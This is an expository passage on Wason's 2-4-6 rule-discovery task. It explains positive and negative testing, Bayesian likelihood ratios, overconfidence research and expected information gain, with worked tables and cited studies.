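Wason's task is one of five possible arrangements of H and T. In the table, the hypothesis is always "increasing by 2" and only the target rule changes. "Conclusive" means the answer refutes the hypothesis, and the triple in brackets is an example.

| Relation | Target rule | Yes to a positive test | No to a positive test | Yes to a negative test | No to a negative test |
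|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H inside T | increasing numbers | ambiguous | impossible | conclusive (2-4-7) | ambiguous |
| H and T overlap | three even numbers, any order | ambiguous | conclusive (1-3-5) | conclusive (4-6-2) | ambiguous |
| H around T | consecutive even numbers, increasing | ambiguous | conclusive (1-3-5) | impossible | ambiguous |
| H and T disjoint | decreasing numbers | impossible | conclusive (6-8-10) | conclusive (6-4-2) | ambiguous |
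| H and T identical | increasing by 2 | ambiguous | impossible | impossible | ambiguous |

In the 2-4-6 task, H and T must overlap if the hypothesis fits 2-4-6, because both sets then contain that triple. One of Wason's students announced that the second number is the first plus one and the third is the first plus four, a rule that 2-4-6 does not fit. Every triple that fits this rule, such as 5-6-9, is still in increasing order, so H was inside T as usual.

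An answer means the same thing in every row where it can occur. For example, a no to a positive test always refutes the hypothesis. The rows differ in which answers can occur. In Wason's task, yeses to positive tests give some information about the other relations. If the target rule were "consecutive even numbers", half of the triples that go up by two would get a no, so a long run of yeses to varied positive tests makes that rule unlikely. But no number of yeses to positive tests can distinguish "increasing by 2" from "increasing".

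H can also end up inside T after starting in another relation to it. Suppose the target rule is "three even numbers" and the hypothesis is "increasing by 2". Positive tests soon show that odd triples fail, and the natural repair is to narrow the hypothesis to "even numbers increasing by 2". All such triples fit the target rule, so H is now inside T and further positive tests can never refute it. Positive tests are good at exposing a hypothesis that covers too much, so someone who uses nothing else will tend to narrow the hypothesis until it is sufficient, and then won't find out that it is too narrow.

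Negative tests are also limited, because each one challenges only the part of the hypothesis that it breaks. The last of the six records that Wason printed shows this. A man of 23 had three yeses for triples that went up by two. He then tried 3-5-1, noting that the numbers "do not necessarily have to be in ascending or descending order", and 5-3-1, because the rule "could be in descending order". Both were negative tests of "increasing by 2", and both got a no. He announced that the numbers must be in ascending order, separated by intervals of two. His negative tests had broken the ascending order, which the target rule does require, but had still used numbers spaced two apart, so he had not yet tested the interval, which was the part of his hypothesis that was wrong.

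### The advertiser's problem

Klayman and Ha apply the same logic to a manufacturer who wants to find the best way to advertise a line of products and believes it is television commercials. The cases are now advertising methods instead of triples, H is the set of television commercials, and T is the set of methods that work.

If any visual medium would in fact work, H is inside T. The manufacturer can run one commercial after another, see each succeed and never learn that the belief is too narrow. The manufacturer can discover the mistake only by trying something it expects to fail, such as a magazine advertisement.

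If humour is what makes the advertisements work, the sets overlap. A serious commercial will fail and a funny newspaper advertisement will succeed, so either kind of test can refute the belief. But if only prime-time commercials work, T lies inside H. Advertisements in newspapers and on posters will fail, as the manufacturer expects, and only a commercial that fails outside prime time can show that the belief is too broad.

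The manufacturer usually cannot know which of these situations is the real one, but can make a reasoned guess from how common successful methods are and how many methods the hypothesis covers. Klayman and Ha give a formula for this.

### Two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation"

"Seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing cases that the hypothesis predicts will not fit the rule, or testing the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Klayman and Ha point out that Popper advised scientists to do the second, whereas psychologists had mostly measured how often people did the first.

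In Wason's task, it is easy to confuse negative testing with trying to refute the hypothesis, because only a triple outside the hypothesis can refute it. But when a hypothesis covers every triple that fits the target rule and others as well, negative tests cannot refute it. A person might believe the rule is "increasing by 2" when it is "consecutive even numbers". They could propose 2-4-7, 1-2-3 and 9-5-1, get a no each time and feel that the hypothesis had survived demanding tests. The positive test 1-3-5 would have refuted it, because that triple fits the hypothesis but not the target rule.

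### Wetherick's objection and Wason's reply

This confusion affected the first published dispute about the task. Wason's 1960 index compared triples with students' written reasons, and he took a high score as a sign of eliminative thinking. According to Nickerson's *Confirmation Bias* (1998), Wetherick objected in 1962 that one cannot tell from a triple what the person who proposed it was trying to do.

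The triple 3-5-7 gets a yes. One student may propose it hoping to support "numbers increasing by two", while another may propose it to eliminate "even numbers ascending" or "a number, its double and its triple". Both students propose the same triple and get the same answer, but only the second is trying to eliminate a rule. The yes also rules out those two rules for a student who never thought of them, and Wetherick argued that this should not count as an attempt at falsification either.

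Wason replied in 1962 and 1968 with further analyses of his original data and new experiments. According to Nickerson, these showed that some participants understood falsification but many did not. Wason concluded that even intelligent people hold on to their hypotheses "with remarkable tenacity" when they can produce confirming evidence.

Klayman and Ha say that Wason and Wetherick meant different things by "disconfirmation", and find the same confusion in a later debate involving Michael Mahoney, Ryan Tweney and others. Wetherick wanted to know whether participants were trying to prove themselves wrong, while Wason's index recorded whether their triples fell outside their stated ideas. Wason could treat the two as nearly the same because he knew that H was inside T, but his participants did not know this. Someone who suspected that "increasing by 2" was too broad would have been right to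 look for a counterexample among triples that go up by two.

Wetherick seems to have been right that the index cannot measure intention. But Wason's conclusion does not depend on the index alone, because most people in his 1968 follow-up said they would check a rule with more triples that fit it. And whatever students had intended, those who proposed only triples that fit their hypothesis had not checked whether it was necessary. McKenzie similarly reports Joshua Klayman's later view that the participants' mistake was overlooking the false negatives that positive tests miss, rather than using positive tests.

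### Leaving the hypothesis in order to support it

A person may propose a triple that does not fit their hypothesis because a no would be reassuring. In the second of Wason's printed records, a 21-year-old woman who found the rule at her first announcement proposed 10-6-4 and gave as her reason "the highest number must go last". The highest number in 10-6-4 comes first, so she presumably expected the no she got. If her reason is taken literally, the triple contradicts it and so counts towards eliminative thinking, though she was checking that her idea held. Just before this, she had proposed 2-5-10 because "the second number does not have to be divided by the first one". She seems to have expected a yes, which would show that a condition she had been considering was unnecessary.

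Cowley and Byrne (2005), in *When Falsification is the Only Path to Truth*, classify tests in a way that separates these two cases. In Nickerson's account, Wetherick sorted triples by whether they fit the hypothesis and whether they fit the target rule, which gives the same four groups as hits, false positives and false negatives. Cowley and Byrne replace the actual answer with the one that the participant expects. Their examples are all tests of "even numbers ascending in twos":

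| Triple | Kind of test | Expected answer | Intention, in their scheme | Answer in Wason's task | Effect on the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | positive | yes | confirm | yes | survives |
| 24-26-28 | positive | no | falsify | yes | survives |
| 5-10-15 | negative | yes | falsify | yes | falsified |
| 23-25-27 | negative | no | confirm | yes | falsified |

Cowley-Cunningham (2015), in *Hypothesis Falsification in the 2-4-6 Number Sequence Test*, suggests that a participant might expect a no to 24-26-28 because they suspect a narrower rule, which covers only numbers ending in 2, 4 and 6, such as 22-24-26. All four triples are in increasing order, so all four get a yes. The yes to 23-25-27 refutes the hypothesis even if the participant meant to support it, and the yes to 24-26-28 does not refute it even if that was the aim.

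Some evidence suggests that people often use negative tests to support their hypothesis. Cowley and Byrne describe a 1996 experiment in which Fenna Poletiek told some participants to try to get their hypothesis rejected. In this group, 54 per cent of the tests were negative tests that participants expected to get a no, and 32 per cent were positive tests that they expected to get a yes. Participants had followed the instruction by testing triples that didn't fit their hypothesis, but they still expected most of their tests to support it. Poletiek concluded that people cannot make sense of falsification as a strategy. Cowley-Cunningham objects that the statistical analysis covered only the first of each participant's three triples, 94 in all, and that negative tests tend to appear later in a session.

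This scheme also wrongly treats what people expect as what they intend. Suppose a person thinks "increasing by 2" is probably right, but proposes 2-4-7 because no other triple seems more likely to prove it wrong. This person expects a no, so the scheme classifies the test as an attempt to confirm, yet it is the kind of test Popper recommended. The scheme counts participants as trying to falsify only if they predict that their hypothesis will fail, which is a strange prediction if they believe it.

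Cowley and Byrne asked 64 people to test a hypothesis that belonged to an imaginary participant called Peter. One group of 16 knew both Peter's hypothesis, "even numbers ascending in twos", and the real rule, "any ascending numbers". In this group, 90 per cent of the tests counted as falsifying. Among people who tested the same hypothesis without knowing the real rule, only 22 per cent of the tests were negative falsifying tests. The experiment shows that people can produce a counterexample to a rule they know to be wrong, but not that those who didn't know the real rule were less willing to find one.

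Farris and Revlin suggest that people may temporarily adopt a rival hypothesis, which can lead to the opposite misreading. Someone who believes the rule is "even numbers" might propose 3-5-7 to try out "odd numbers". An experimenter who has recorded only "odd numbers" will count this as a positive test, although it is a negative test of what the person believes.

### When the answers are noisy

Everything so far depends on three assumptions that Klayman and Ha identify in laboratory tasks of this type: the answers contain no errors, only one exact rule counts as correct, however close another comes, and a correct rule must be both sufficient and necessary. The manufacturer might be willing to drop the last two, since it can still sell its products if it believes in television commercials and overlooks magazines. If the answers can contain errors, however, a test no longer proves the same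 thing.

Outside the laboratory, even the best possible rule leads to some wrong predictions. A good commercial may flop because of the weather, or the sales figures may be wrong. The "impossible" entries in the table of relations then become possible, and an answer will sometimes appear to refute a correct hypothesis. If an experimenter misjudged one triple in twenty at random, a person testing the correct rule would have a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one wrong answer in ten tests. Someone who gave up a hypothesis after one contrary answer would therefore often reject the correct rule.

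A falsification is therefore no longer conclusive, and each answer only makes the hypothesis more or less probable. Klayman and Ha measure the value of a test by how far it should move this probability on average, in either direction. For a positive test, they derive:

expected change in belief = 2 × (z − e) × p

Here p is the probability that the hypothesis is the best possible rule, z is the overall chance that a case that fits the hypothesis will fail, and e is the chance that it would fail even if the hypothesis were the best rule.

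Suppose the manufacturer gives the belief in television commercials a 50 per cent chance of being the best rule. If it is, 20 per cent of commercials will flop, and if it isn't, 60 per cent will. The overall chance of a flop is then 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a flop lowers the probability of the hypothesis from 50 to 25 per cent, and a success raises it to about 67 per cent. A flop changes the probability more but is less likely, so each outcome contributes 10 percentage points to the average change. The total is 20 points, which matches the formula's result of 2 × (0.4 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.2.

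Klayman and Ha show that the two contributions are always equal on this measure, even without noise. When z is above one half, a success moves belief more than a failure does, because it is more surprising. This weakens the idea that only falsifications are useful, although without noise a falsification is still the only conclusive answer.

Even when results are noisy, positive tests cannot distinguish a hypothesis from a broader rule that includes it, as in Wason's task. If the manufacturer is deciding between only "television commercials" and "any visual medium", commercials should flop equally often whichever is right. Then z equals e, and the expected change in belief from another commercial is zero. A negative test can still distinguish the two rules. If one answer in twenty is wrong, a yes to 2-4-7 is 19 times as likely under "increasing" as under "increasing by 2". Repeating 2-4-7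 would add nothing if the answers were error-free, but here a second yes raises the ratio to 361 to one, provided the errors are independent.

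## Why a few confirmations produce too much confidence

The 19 to one in the last example is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an answer if one rule is right divided by its probability if another rule is right. By Bayes' rule, the new odds between the two rules equal the old odds multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 19 changes the odds a great deal. When an answer is equally likely under both rules, the ratio is one, and the odds stay the same however many times a person hears that answer.

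Suppose again that the answers are free of errors, and someone who believes the rule is "increasing by 2" proposes 8-10-12. The answer is certain to be yes whether the rule is "increasing by 2" or just "increasing". The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, so the yes favours neither rule. Yet people usually announce a rule after a few answers like this.

### Three yeses that should change nothing

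In the earlier example with five rules, a person who took 2-4-6 as a random example of the target rule gave "consecutive even numbers" a probability of 62 per cent. Suppose this person now proposes 8-10-12, 10-12-14 and 14-16-18, and hears yes each time. All three triples fit all five rules, so the probabilities should not change. The last column of the table shows the probabilities the person would reach by forgetting who chose the triples and treating them as three more random examples of the rule.

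| Rule | After 2-4-6 | After three yeses, reasoning correctly | After three yeses, treated as random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | 62% | 62% | 94% |
| Increasing by 2 | 31% | 31% | 6% |
| Increasing in equal steps | 5.5% | 5.5% | under 0.01% |
| Three even numbers, any order | 0.5% | 0.5% | almost 0 |
| Any increasing numbers | 0.4% | 0.4% | almost 0 |

Each random draw would favour the first rule over the second by two to one. Four of them would favour it by sixteen to one, which gives the 94 per cent. The right rule falls to about one chance in 440 million. Being suspicious of 2-4-6 does little to prevent this mistake. A person who starts by giving each rule 20 per cent, and then treats the three self-chosen triples as random draws, still ends up 89 per cent sure of the narrowest rule.

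If the experimenter had drawn three more triples at random from those that fit the rule "increasing", it would be extremely unlikely for all three to consist of consecutive even numbers. When the participant picks the triples, they all do, because the participant chose them to fit that hypothesis.

The idea that people in the 2-4-6 task reason this way is a conjecture. Its support comes from other tasks, such as Navarro, Dry and Lee's experiment, in which the story about how the examples had arisen did not affect people's answers. The jackpot experiment suggests that people pay some attention to where an example came from, but it varied only the origin of 2-4-6, not of the triples that people made up afterwards.

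Some yeses do carry information. A yes to 3-5-7 eliminates both rules that require even numbers, which justifiably raises the probability of "increasing by 2" from 31 to 84 per cent. But the odds favouring "increasing by 2" over "increasing" stay at 71 to one, because a yes was certain under either rule. So when the student announced "a progression of adding two" after 1-3-5, 16-18-20 and 99-101-103, those tests justified some of her confidence, but only relative to narrower rules.

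McKenzie uses "confirmation bias" for any way of testing or evaluating a hypothesis that systematically leaves people too confident in it, and he argues that positive testing alone does not have this effect. Someone who proposes the three even triples, and realises that the answers cannot separate the five rules, learns nothing about which rule is right, so they correctly keep their confidence at 62 per cent. The excess confidence arises when people evaluate the answers, and researchers have explained this error in several ways.

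### Considering only one hypothesis

A likelihood ratio requires two probabilities, but a person who thinks only about "increasing by 2" has just one. They know that the hypothesis predicted a yes and that the answer was yes. In 1979 Michael Doherty and his colleagues introduced the term pseudodiagnosticity for a related habit, judging evidence by how well it fits one hypothesis without asking how well it fits the rival.

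*On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1982 experiment with 65 advanced medical students. Each student read about a patient with a fever and a rash, who had one of two equally common diseases. The page showed that 84 per cent of people with disease A have the rash. Stickers covered three other figures, and the student could peel off only one. Two concerned fever. The third was the percentage of people with disease B who have the rash, which the student needed to interpret the 84 per cent. If it is also 84, the rash does not help tell the diseases apart, and if it is 10, the patient very probably has disease A. Each student did two problems of this kind, and only 11 of the 65 chose the useful figure both times.

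The first of the 1996 experiments also measured confidence. In one version, students had to work out whether a friend lived on Street X or Street Y. They knew that the friend's house was worth over $100,000, as were 81 per cent of the houses on Street X. Of the 155 students, who each solved this problem or a similar one, 45 uncovered the same statistic for the rival hypothesis (57 per cent for Street Y). Another 69 asked for a second fact about the hypothesis they already had a figure for, and 41 asked for that second fact about the rival. Among those who reached the expected conclusion, average confidence was 68.3 per cent in the first group, 68.5 per cent in the second and 66.5 per cent in the third.

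So students were equally sure whether or not they had a second figure to compare. The 81 per cent figure alone is some evidence for Street X, since the figure for an unknown street is likely to be lower. But if the other street's figure is 57 per cent and both streets were equally likely beforehand, the probability of Street X is only about 59 per cent, so even the students who had chosen to see that figure were too confident.

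Reminding people that evidence may fit both hypotheses helps a little. In a later experiment, students knew that they had met an imaginary creature called a Glom, and chose figures to convince a colleague that it was not a Fizo. Some could already see that 85 per cent of Gloms and 88 per cent of Fizos shared a particular feature. Of these students, 30 per cent chose paired figures for the same feature in both creatures as far as possible, twice the rate among students who had seen a feature that separated the creatures well. People also do much better when they see the figures for both hypotheses side by side. Doherty and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Richard Skov and Steven Sherman in which participants who saw figures this way strongly preferred the questions that best distinguished Gloms from Fizos.

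Side-by-side figures do not remove every error, though. In McKenzie's example, Gloms and Fizos are equally common, and 10 per cent of Gloms and 50 per cent of Fizos wear hula hoops. If a creature is asked whether it wears one and says "no", the probability that it is a Glom rises from 50 to 64 per cent. If it says "yes", the probability falls to 17 per cent. With figures like these, participants in a 1992 study by Louisa Slowiaczek and colleagues gave average answers of 62 and 27 per cent. They barely misjudged the weak evidence for the Glom hypothesis but greatly underrated the strong evidence against it. Because "no" is the more common answer, these judgments average 51.5 per cent over many creatures, when they should average 50. This bias seems too small to explain how confident people are in their hypotheses in the 2-4-6 task.

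All of this evidence comes from outside the 2-4-6 task. Doherty and colleagues say only that the 2-4-6 results are consistent with people paying too little attention to alternatives. The medical students also knew that disease B existed and could have uncovered the figure for it, whereas people doing the 2-4-6 task must think of a rival rule themselves. Once they have thought of "increasing", they need no more information to see that it also predicts a yes to 8-10-12, so the difficulty may lie in thinking of the rival at all.

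The 1960 results give this version some direct support, since ten students found the right rule soon after hearing that their first one was wrong. Wason suggested that the yeses had "blocked the notion that there might be any alternative". It is equally possible that no alternative had occurred to these students, and that the yeses gave them no reason to look for one.

### Judging by one's own record

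People might also become confident because their predictions keep coming true. Asking them how sure they are after every answer would help to study this, but Wason did not ask. A student's announcement shows only that their confidence had passed some level, which may vary from person to person. A different task does provide ratings after each answer.

Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018), in *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*, asked 552 people online to learn what the made-up word "daxxy" meant. On each of 24 trials, participants saw an object, said whether it was daxxy, and learned whether they were right. Then they said whether they were certain that they knew what the word meant. The objects varied in features such as colour, shape and size, and the ten hidden rules ranged from simple ones such as "red" to complicated ones such as "red or small,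 but not both".

The researchers also built a model of an ideal learner, which calculated how probable each possible rule was after each object. The model predicted quite well how many objects people would classify correctly, but it was worse at predicting how certain they felt. The best single predictor of certainty was the participant's accuracy over the previous five trials, which accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in average certainty across trials and rules.

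When the researchers entered several predictors together, recent accuracy had a standardised weight of 0.69 and the total number of correct answers had a weight of 0.54. The ideal learner's uncertainty about which objects were daxxy had a weight of −0.34. Its uncertainty about which rule was right had a weight of only −0.10, which was not reliably different from zero. Uncertainty about the rule is the kind that matters in the 2-4-6 task, because someone can be right about every triple they propose and still have several rules to choose between.

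In a third experiment, 536 people said after each response whether they were certain it was right, and their recent accuracy again best predicted their certainty. The second experiment is harder to interpret. Its 577 participants saw all eight objects at once, already labelled, and said whether they were certain of the rule before sorting the objects themselves. Their sorting accuracy best predicted their certainty, which Martí and colleagues take as further evidence that people judge by their performance. But these participants had not yet sorted anything or received any feedback when they said whether they were certain. Their accuracy probably reflects how well they had understood the rule, which could also explain part of the link between accuracy and certainty in the other two experiments.

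If people do judge by their record, the 2-4-6 task will mislead them badly, because someone who proposes only triples that fit a sufficient rule has a perfect record. In the daxxy task, a perfect record is evidence that a person has learned the rule, because the computer chose the objects and some of them did not fit it. Someone guessing would get five in a row right only once in 32 times.

Three yeses in the 2-4-6 task can look even more impressive. About one triple in seven is in increasing order, so three triples picked at random would all get a yes only about once in 343 times. The person therefore has excellent evidence that their hypothesis is related to the target rule, but no evidence against its being too narrow.

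### Paying for a useless confirmation

These studies do not show directly that a useless confirmation raises belief. Jones and Sugden (2000) come closer in *Positive confirmation bias in the acquisition of information*, which uses a version of the selection task, another of Wason's puzzles. They asked whether people would pay for information that could not help them, and what people would do with it afterwards.

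In one of the stories, inspectors have written the position of each house's electricity meter on one side of a card and its colour on the other. The participant sees four cards, showing "outside", "inside", "red" and "violet", and must judge whether every outside meter in this sample of four is red. The "outside" card could refute the statement by having "violet" on the back, and the "violet" card could refute it by having "outside" on the back. The "red" card cannot refute it, because a red meter that is outside fits the statement and the statement does not apply to one that is inside.

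Participants lost one point for each card they turned over and gained eight for a correct judgment. At the end, each point gave a 1 per cent chance of winning £10. The 120 participants, most of them students at the University of East Anglia, did six such problems with different stories and then repeated the first one.

In the first six problems, people bought the useless card, the equivalent of "red", 33 per cent of the time, and then let it affect their judgment. They judged the statement true in 74 per cent of the 190 cases where the back of the card agreed with it, but in only 43 per cent of the 51 cases where it did not. The two figures should have been about the same, since neither result had any bearing on the statement.

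These people understood refutation well. They judged the statement false in 152 of the 157 cases where they turned over a card that contradicted it, and true in 176 of the 182 cases where they turned over both useful cards and found no contradiction. Their mistake was to count an irrelevant agreement as support. Jones and Sugden call this a form of positive confirmation bias, an excessive tendency to look for confirming evidence and, in this case, to rely on it.

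Misreading may also explain some of the difference between 74 and 43 per cent. A person who takes "every outside meter is red" to mean "every red meter is outside" as well will think a red meter inside a house refutes the statement. Jones and Sugden avoided the word "if" to make this misreading less likely, but they could not rule it out. Some of the 241 cases also came from the same people, so the statistical test makes the result look somewhat firmer than it is.

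Most people who bought the useless "red" card kept buying it even after several problems. In the first problem, 29 people bought it together with the "outside" card, and some of them also bought the "violet" card. By the seventh problem, after learning their results on the first six, 18 of them were still buying one of these combinations and only six had switched to the two useful cards. Jones and Sugden explain this by how often the strategy succeeds. For a typical pack of cards, turning over "outside" alone leads to the right judgment 84 per cent of the time. So does turning over "outside" and "red" and judging the statement true if at least one card agrees with it and neither contradicts it. Buying the useless card loses them a point but does not cause extra errors, so people have little chance to notice that it is useless.

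The 2-4-6 task could similarly sustain the same habit, because participants get useless yes answers along with useful ones, such as the yes to 3-5-7. But the selection task gives people the statement and all the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how they behave when they also have to think up the rule and the tests.

### What keeps people testing

Confidence also affects how much evidence people collect. According to Baer and Kidd's *Learning with certainty in childhood*, learners keep their beliefs when they feel certain and look for more information when they feel uninformed. If this holds in the 2-4-6 task, early overconfidence would persist because the person stops testing before reaching a triple that could correct it. The task provides direct evidence about when people stop, but not about how sure they feel.

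In *Rational Hypothesis-Testing Strategies in a Rule Discovery Task*, Vallee-Tourangeau and New (1998) varied whether a yes was good or bad news. They gave 62 undergraduates the usual starting triple and target rule, but the numbers stood for amounts of three chemicals. In one story, the combination 2-4-6 had killed a plague-carrying rat, and the students had to find out which combinations were lethal to the rats. In the other, researchers were trying to cure elephant calves of a parasite, and 2-4-6 had killed the calf as well. The students had to find out which combinations were lethal to the calves. A yes therefore meant a dead rat in the first story and a dead calf in the second.

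Students with the rat story proposed 7.5 triples on average before announcing a rule, and 8 of the 31 got it right. Students with the elephant story proposed 12.3, and 16 of 31 got it right. In the rat group, 33 per cent of triples received a no, compared with 62 per cent in the elephant group. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task*, a later paper, reports the same pattern and concludes that people in the standard task place a higher value on triples that get a yes unless they have a reason not to.

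The elephant story makes negative tests the natural choice. A student who thinks that "increasing by 2" is lethal and wants a calf to live will try a combination that does not increase by 2. If the numbers still increase in some other way, the calf dies, which refutes the hypothesis. But it is not clear that the students succeeded this way. Both groups proposed about the same number of triples that had unequal steps and got a yes (1.5 and 1.9 on average), and these are the triples that refute the usual narrow rules. The groups differed more in the variety of triples that got a no. The students may also have kept testing because they cared about the calves, without feeling any less sure of their hypothesis.

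People also test for longer when their first guesses fail. Branchini and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sandrine Rossi and colleagues in which the target rule was "decreasing numbers" and 2-4-6 served as a counterexample. Participants still tended to begin with rules about increasing numbers, so their triples got a no. They proposed almost twice as many triples before their first announcement as people who had 2-4-6 as an example of "increasing numbers", and more than half of them got the rule right on that first announcement. This fits the idea that people stop searching after a run of yeses. But someone who weighed every answer correctly would also search for longer after a series of noes, because each no would leave them without a rule to announce.

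People who announce a rule early may be testing it rather than expressing confidence in it. Wason pointed out that someone who relies only on confirming evidence can find out whether a rule is right only by announcing it.

This may describe some of the students who made several wrong announcements, but those who were wrong once were surprised, which suggests that it is not the main explanation. When people can announce only once, the announcement has no value as a test. Yet in the Leuven experiment by Van der Henst and colleagues, which allowed a single announcement, the students with plain numbers still stopped after very few triples. In the rat story, 23 of 31 students used their only announcement on a wrong rule. These comparisons involve different experiments, and participants may not always have realised that they would get only one attempt. An experiment that changed only the penalty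 for a wrong announcement would test this explanation better.

### When it is reasonable to stop early

Even a perfect reasoner would stop testing at some point. Whether another test is worth making depends on how likely it is to improve the final answer, how much money or effort it takes, and how serious a mistake would be. In Jones and Sugden's card problem, with a typical pack, a person who turns over no cards and judges the statement true will be right 64 per cent of the time. Turning over one useful card raises this to 84 per cent, and turning over both raises it to 100. Each card costs 12.5 per cent of the reward, so both are worth buying. If the price were 18 per cent, it would be best to buy only one, and above 20 per cent it would be best to buy none.

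The next table applies the same kind of calculation to the 2-4-6 task, using the five rules. It assumes a person who takes 2-4-6 as a random example, evaluates every answer correctly, and chooses triples that separate the remaining rules. The target rule is "increasing", so every answer is yes. The last column shows how much the next triple is expected to raise the chance of announcing the right rule.

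| Evidence so far | Leading rule | Its probability | Next triple | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-4-6 | consecutive even numbers | 62% | 3-5-7 | 31 points |
| yes to 3-5-7 | increasing by 2 | 84% | 1-4-7 | 15 points |
| yes to 1-4-7 | increasing in equal steps | 93% | 2-4-7 | 7 points |
| yes to 2-4-7 | any increasing numbers | 100% | none needed | none |

If a wrong announcement is as bad as having to propose ten triples, a test is worth making when it raises the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points. This person should therefore propose 3-5-7 and 1-4-7, stop, and announce "increasing in equal steps". The announcement is wrong, but the person has made no error of reasoning. If a wrong announcement were as bad as having to propose twenty triples, the third test would be worth making and would reveal the right rule. A more suspicious person, who starts by giving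 each rule a 20 per cent chance, should expect gains of 20, 33 and 50 points from the same three triples, and so should make all three tests in either case.

If people in the 2-4-6 task stop after three or four triples, it is therefore hard to say from that alone that they stop too early. Wason never said how many extra triples were worth testing to avoid a wrong announcement, so some students may have struck a reasonable balance between testing few triples and being right. The effort of testing is a much weaker excuse for the triples they chose. Proposing 8-10-12 takes as much effort as proposing 3-5-7, but the expected gain from 8-10-12 is zero in every row of the table.

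## Choosing the most informative test

The last table scored each triple by how much it should raise the chance of announcing the right rule. Researchers more often use expected information gain, which is the average amount by which a test should reduce uncertainty about the rule. Oaksford and Chater (1994), in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*, illustrate the idea with a metallurgist who has several theories about how temperature affects a metal's strength. The most informative temperatures to try are those at which the theories make different predictions. In the 2-4-6 task, the rival rules correspond to the theories and the triples to the temperatures.

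### Uncertainty in bits

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. For a list of rules of which exactly one is right, it is:

entropy = the sum, over all the rules, of p × log₂(1/p)

Here p is the probability of each rule, and the result is in bits. Two equally likely rules give an entropy of 1 bit, four give 2 bits and eight give 3. The five rules in the running example give 2.32 bits if they are equally likely. The entropy falls to 1.25 bits for someone who takes 2-4-6 as a random example of the target rule and so gives "consecutive even numbers" a probability of 62 per cent. It is zero for someone who is certain of one rule, even if that rule is wrong.

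To find the most informative triple, a person would do the following:

1. List the rules that are still possible, with their probabilities.
2. Take a candidate triple and work out which answer each rule predicts. The probabilities of the rules that predict a yes add up to the chance of a yes.
3. For each answer, cross out the rules that it would contradict, rescale the other probabilities so that they add up to one, and calculate the entropy.
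4. Average the two entropies, weighting each by the chance of its answer. The expected information gain is the present entropy minus this average.
5. Do the same for other triples and choose the one with the lowest average entropy, which is also the one with the highest gain.

The triple 2-4-10 fits two of the five rules, "three even numbers" and "any increasing numbers", and breaks the other three. If all five are equally likely, a yes would leave two rules and 1 bit of uncertainty, while a no would leave three rules and 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.58 = 1.35 bits, so the expected gain is 2.32 − 1.35 = 0.97 bits.

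*Dynamics of Rule Induction by Making Queries* (Ginzburg and Sejnowski, 1996) shows that when the answers contain no errors, the expected gain equals the entropy of the answer, so the best triple is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. A yes-or-no answer is hardest to predict when yes and no are equally likely. Its expected gain is then 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

### The five rules again

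The next table applies this to seven triples. The third column assumes that the five rules are equally likely. The last column uses the unequal probabilities that a person would assign if they took 2-4-6 as a random example.

| Triple | Rules that predict a yes | Gain, equal probabilities | Gain, unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-10-12 | all five | 0 | 0 |
| 9-5-1 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1-4-9 | any increasing | 0.72 | 0.04 |
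| 6-4-2 | three even numbers | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| 1-4-7 | equal steps, any increasing | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 2-4-10 | three even numbers, any increasing | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 3-5-7 | increasing by 2, equal steps, any increasing | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The first two triples give no information because every rule gives the same answer for them: 8-10-12 is a positive test of every rule, and 9-5-1 is a negative test of them all. The same is true of 5,988 of the 8,000 possible triples, and a triple picked at random gives 0.19 bits of information on average.

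If the five rules are equally likely, a person can start with 2-4-10. If the target rule is "any increasing numbers", the answer is yes, which leaves only that rule and "three even numbers". Testing 1-4-9 then separates the two and gives a full bit of information. A second yes identifies the target rule after two tests. Some of the other rules take three tests, and the average over all five is 2.4, the lowest possible with yes-or-no questions.

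With an even number of equally likely rules, the ideal test is a case that exactly half of them accept. Navarro and Perfors call this bisection and compare it with the game of twenty questions, in which players trying to identify a person often first ask whether it is a man or a woman. With 32 rules, there are 5 bits of uncertainty. Testing a case that 16 rules accept always leaves 4 bits, while testing a case that only one rule accepts leaves 4.8 bits on average, because the likely answer eliminates just one rule. Navarro and Perfors also show that an even split is still the best test when the rules have exceptions or some of the answers are wrong, though each answer then gives less information. If one answer in twenty is wrong at random, an even split gives 0.71 bits instead of 1.

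The unequal probabilities greatly change the ranking of the triples. The triple 2-4-10 falls from 0.97 bits to 0.08, because a person who trusts the example is 99 per cent sure that the answer will be no. The value of 3-5-7 hardly changes, because the same person thinks a yes is 37 per cent likely. This person is right to prefer 3-5-7, since by their own probabilities they should need 2.06 tests on average to identify the rule if they start with it, and 2.37 if they start with 2-4-10.

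In Wason's task, however, where the target rule is "any increasing numbers", this sensible choice is slower. The trusting person needs three tests, as in the previous section's table, while someone who starts with 2-4-10 needs only two. A test's value depends on the probabilities a person gives the possible rules, so someone with misleading probabilities will choose tests that suit those probabilities.

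### Other ways of scoring a test

A test that is more likely to refute the current hypothesis is not necessarily more informative, though a follower of Popper might prefer it. Suppose the five rules are equally likely and the hypothesis is "increasing by 2". The triple 2-6-10 would refute it if any of three other rules is right, so the chance of refutation is 60 per cent. For 3-5-7, the chance is 40 per cent. Both triples bring 0.97 bits, because both divide the rules three to two. If a test is certain to refute a hypothesis, the person already knows that the hypothesis is wrong, and the answer brings no information.

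Hoenkamp (1989), in *'Confirmation bias' in rule discovery and the principle of maximum entropy*, compared the two scores for positive and negative tests in general. He argued that researchers usually repair a theory after a contrary result rather than abandon it, so they need tests that locate the fault, and the test most likely to expose a fault may not be the best at locating it. Suppose 10 per cent of the cases inside the hypothesis fit the target rule, and 30 per cent of the cases outside it do. A random positive test would refute the hypothesis nine times in ten but provide only 0.47 bits of information by Hoenkamp's measure. A random negative test would provide 0.88 bits, although it would refute the hypothesis only three times in ten.

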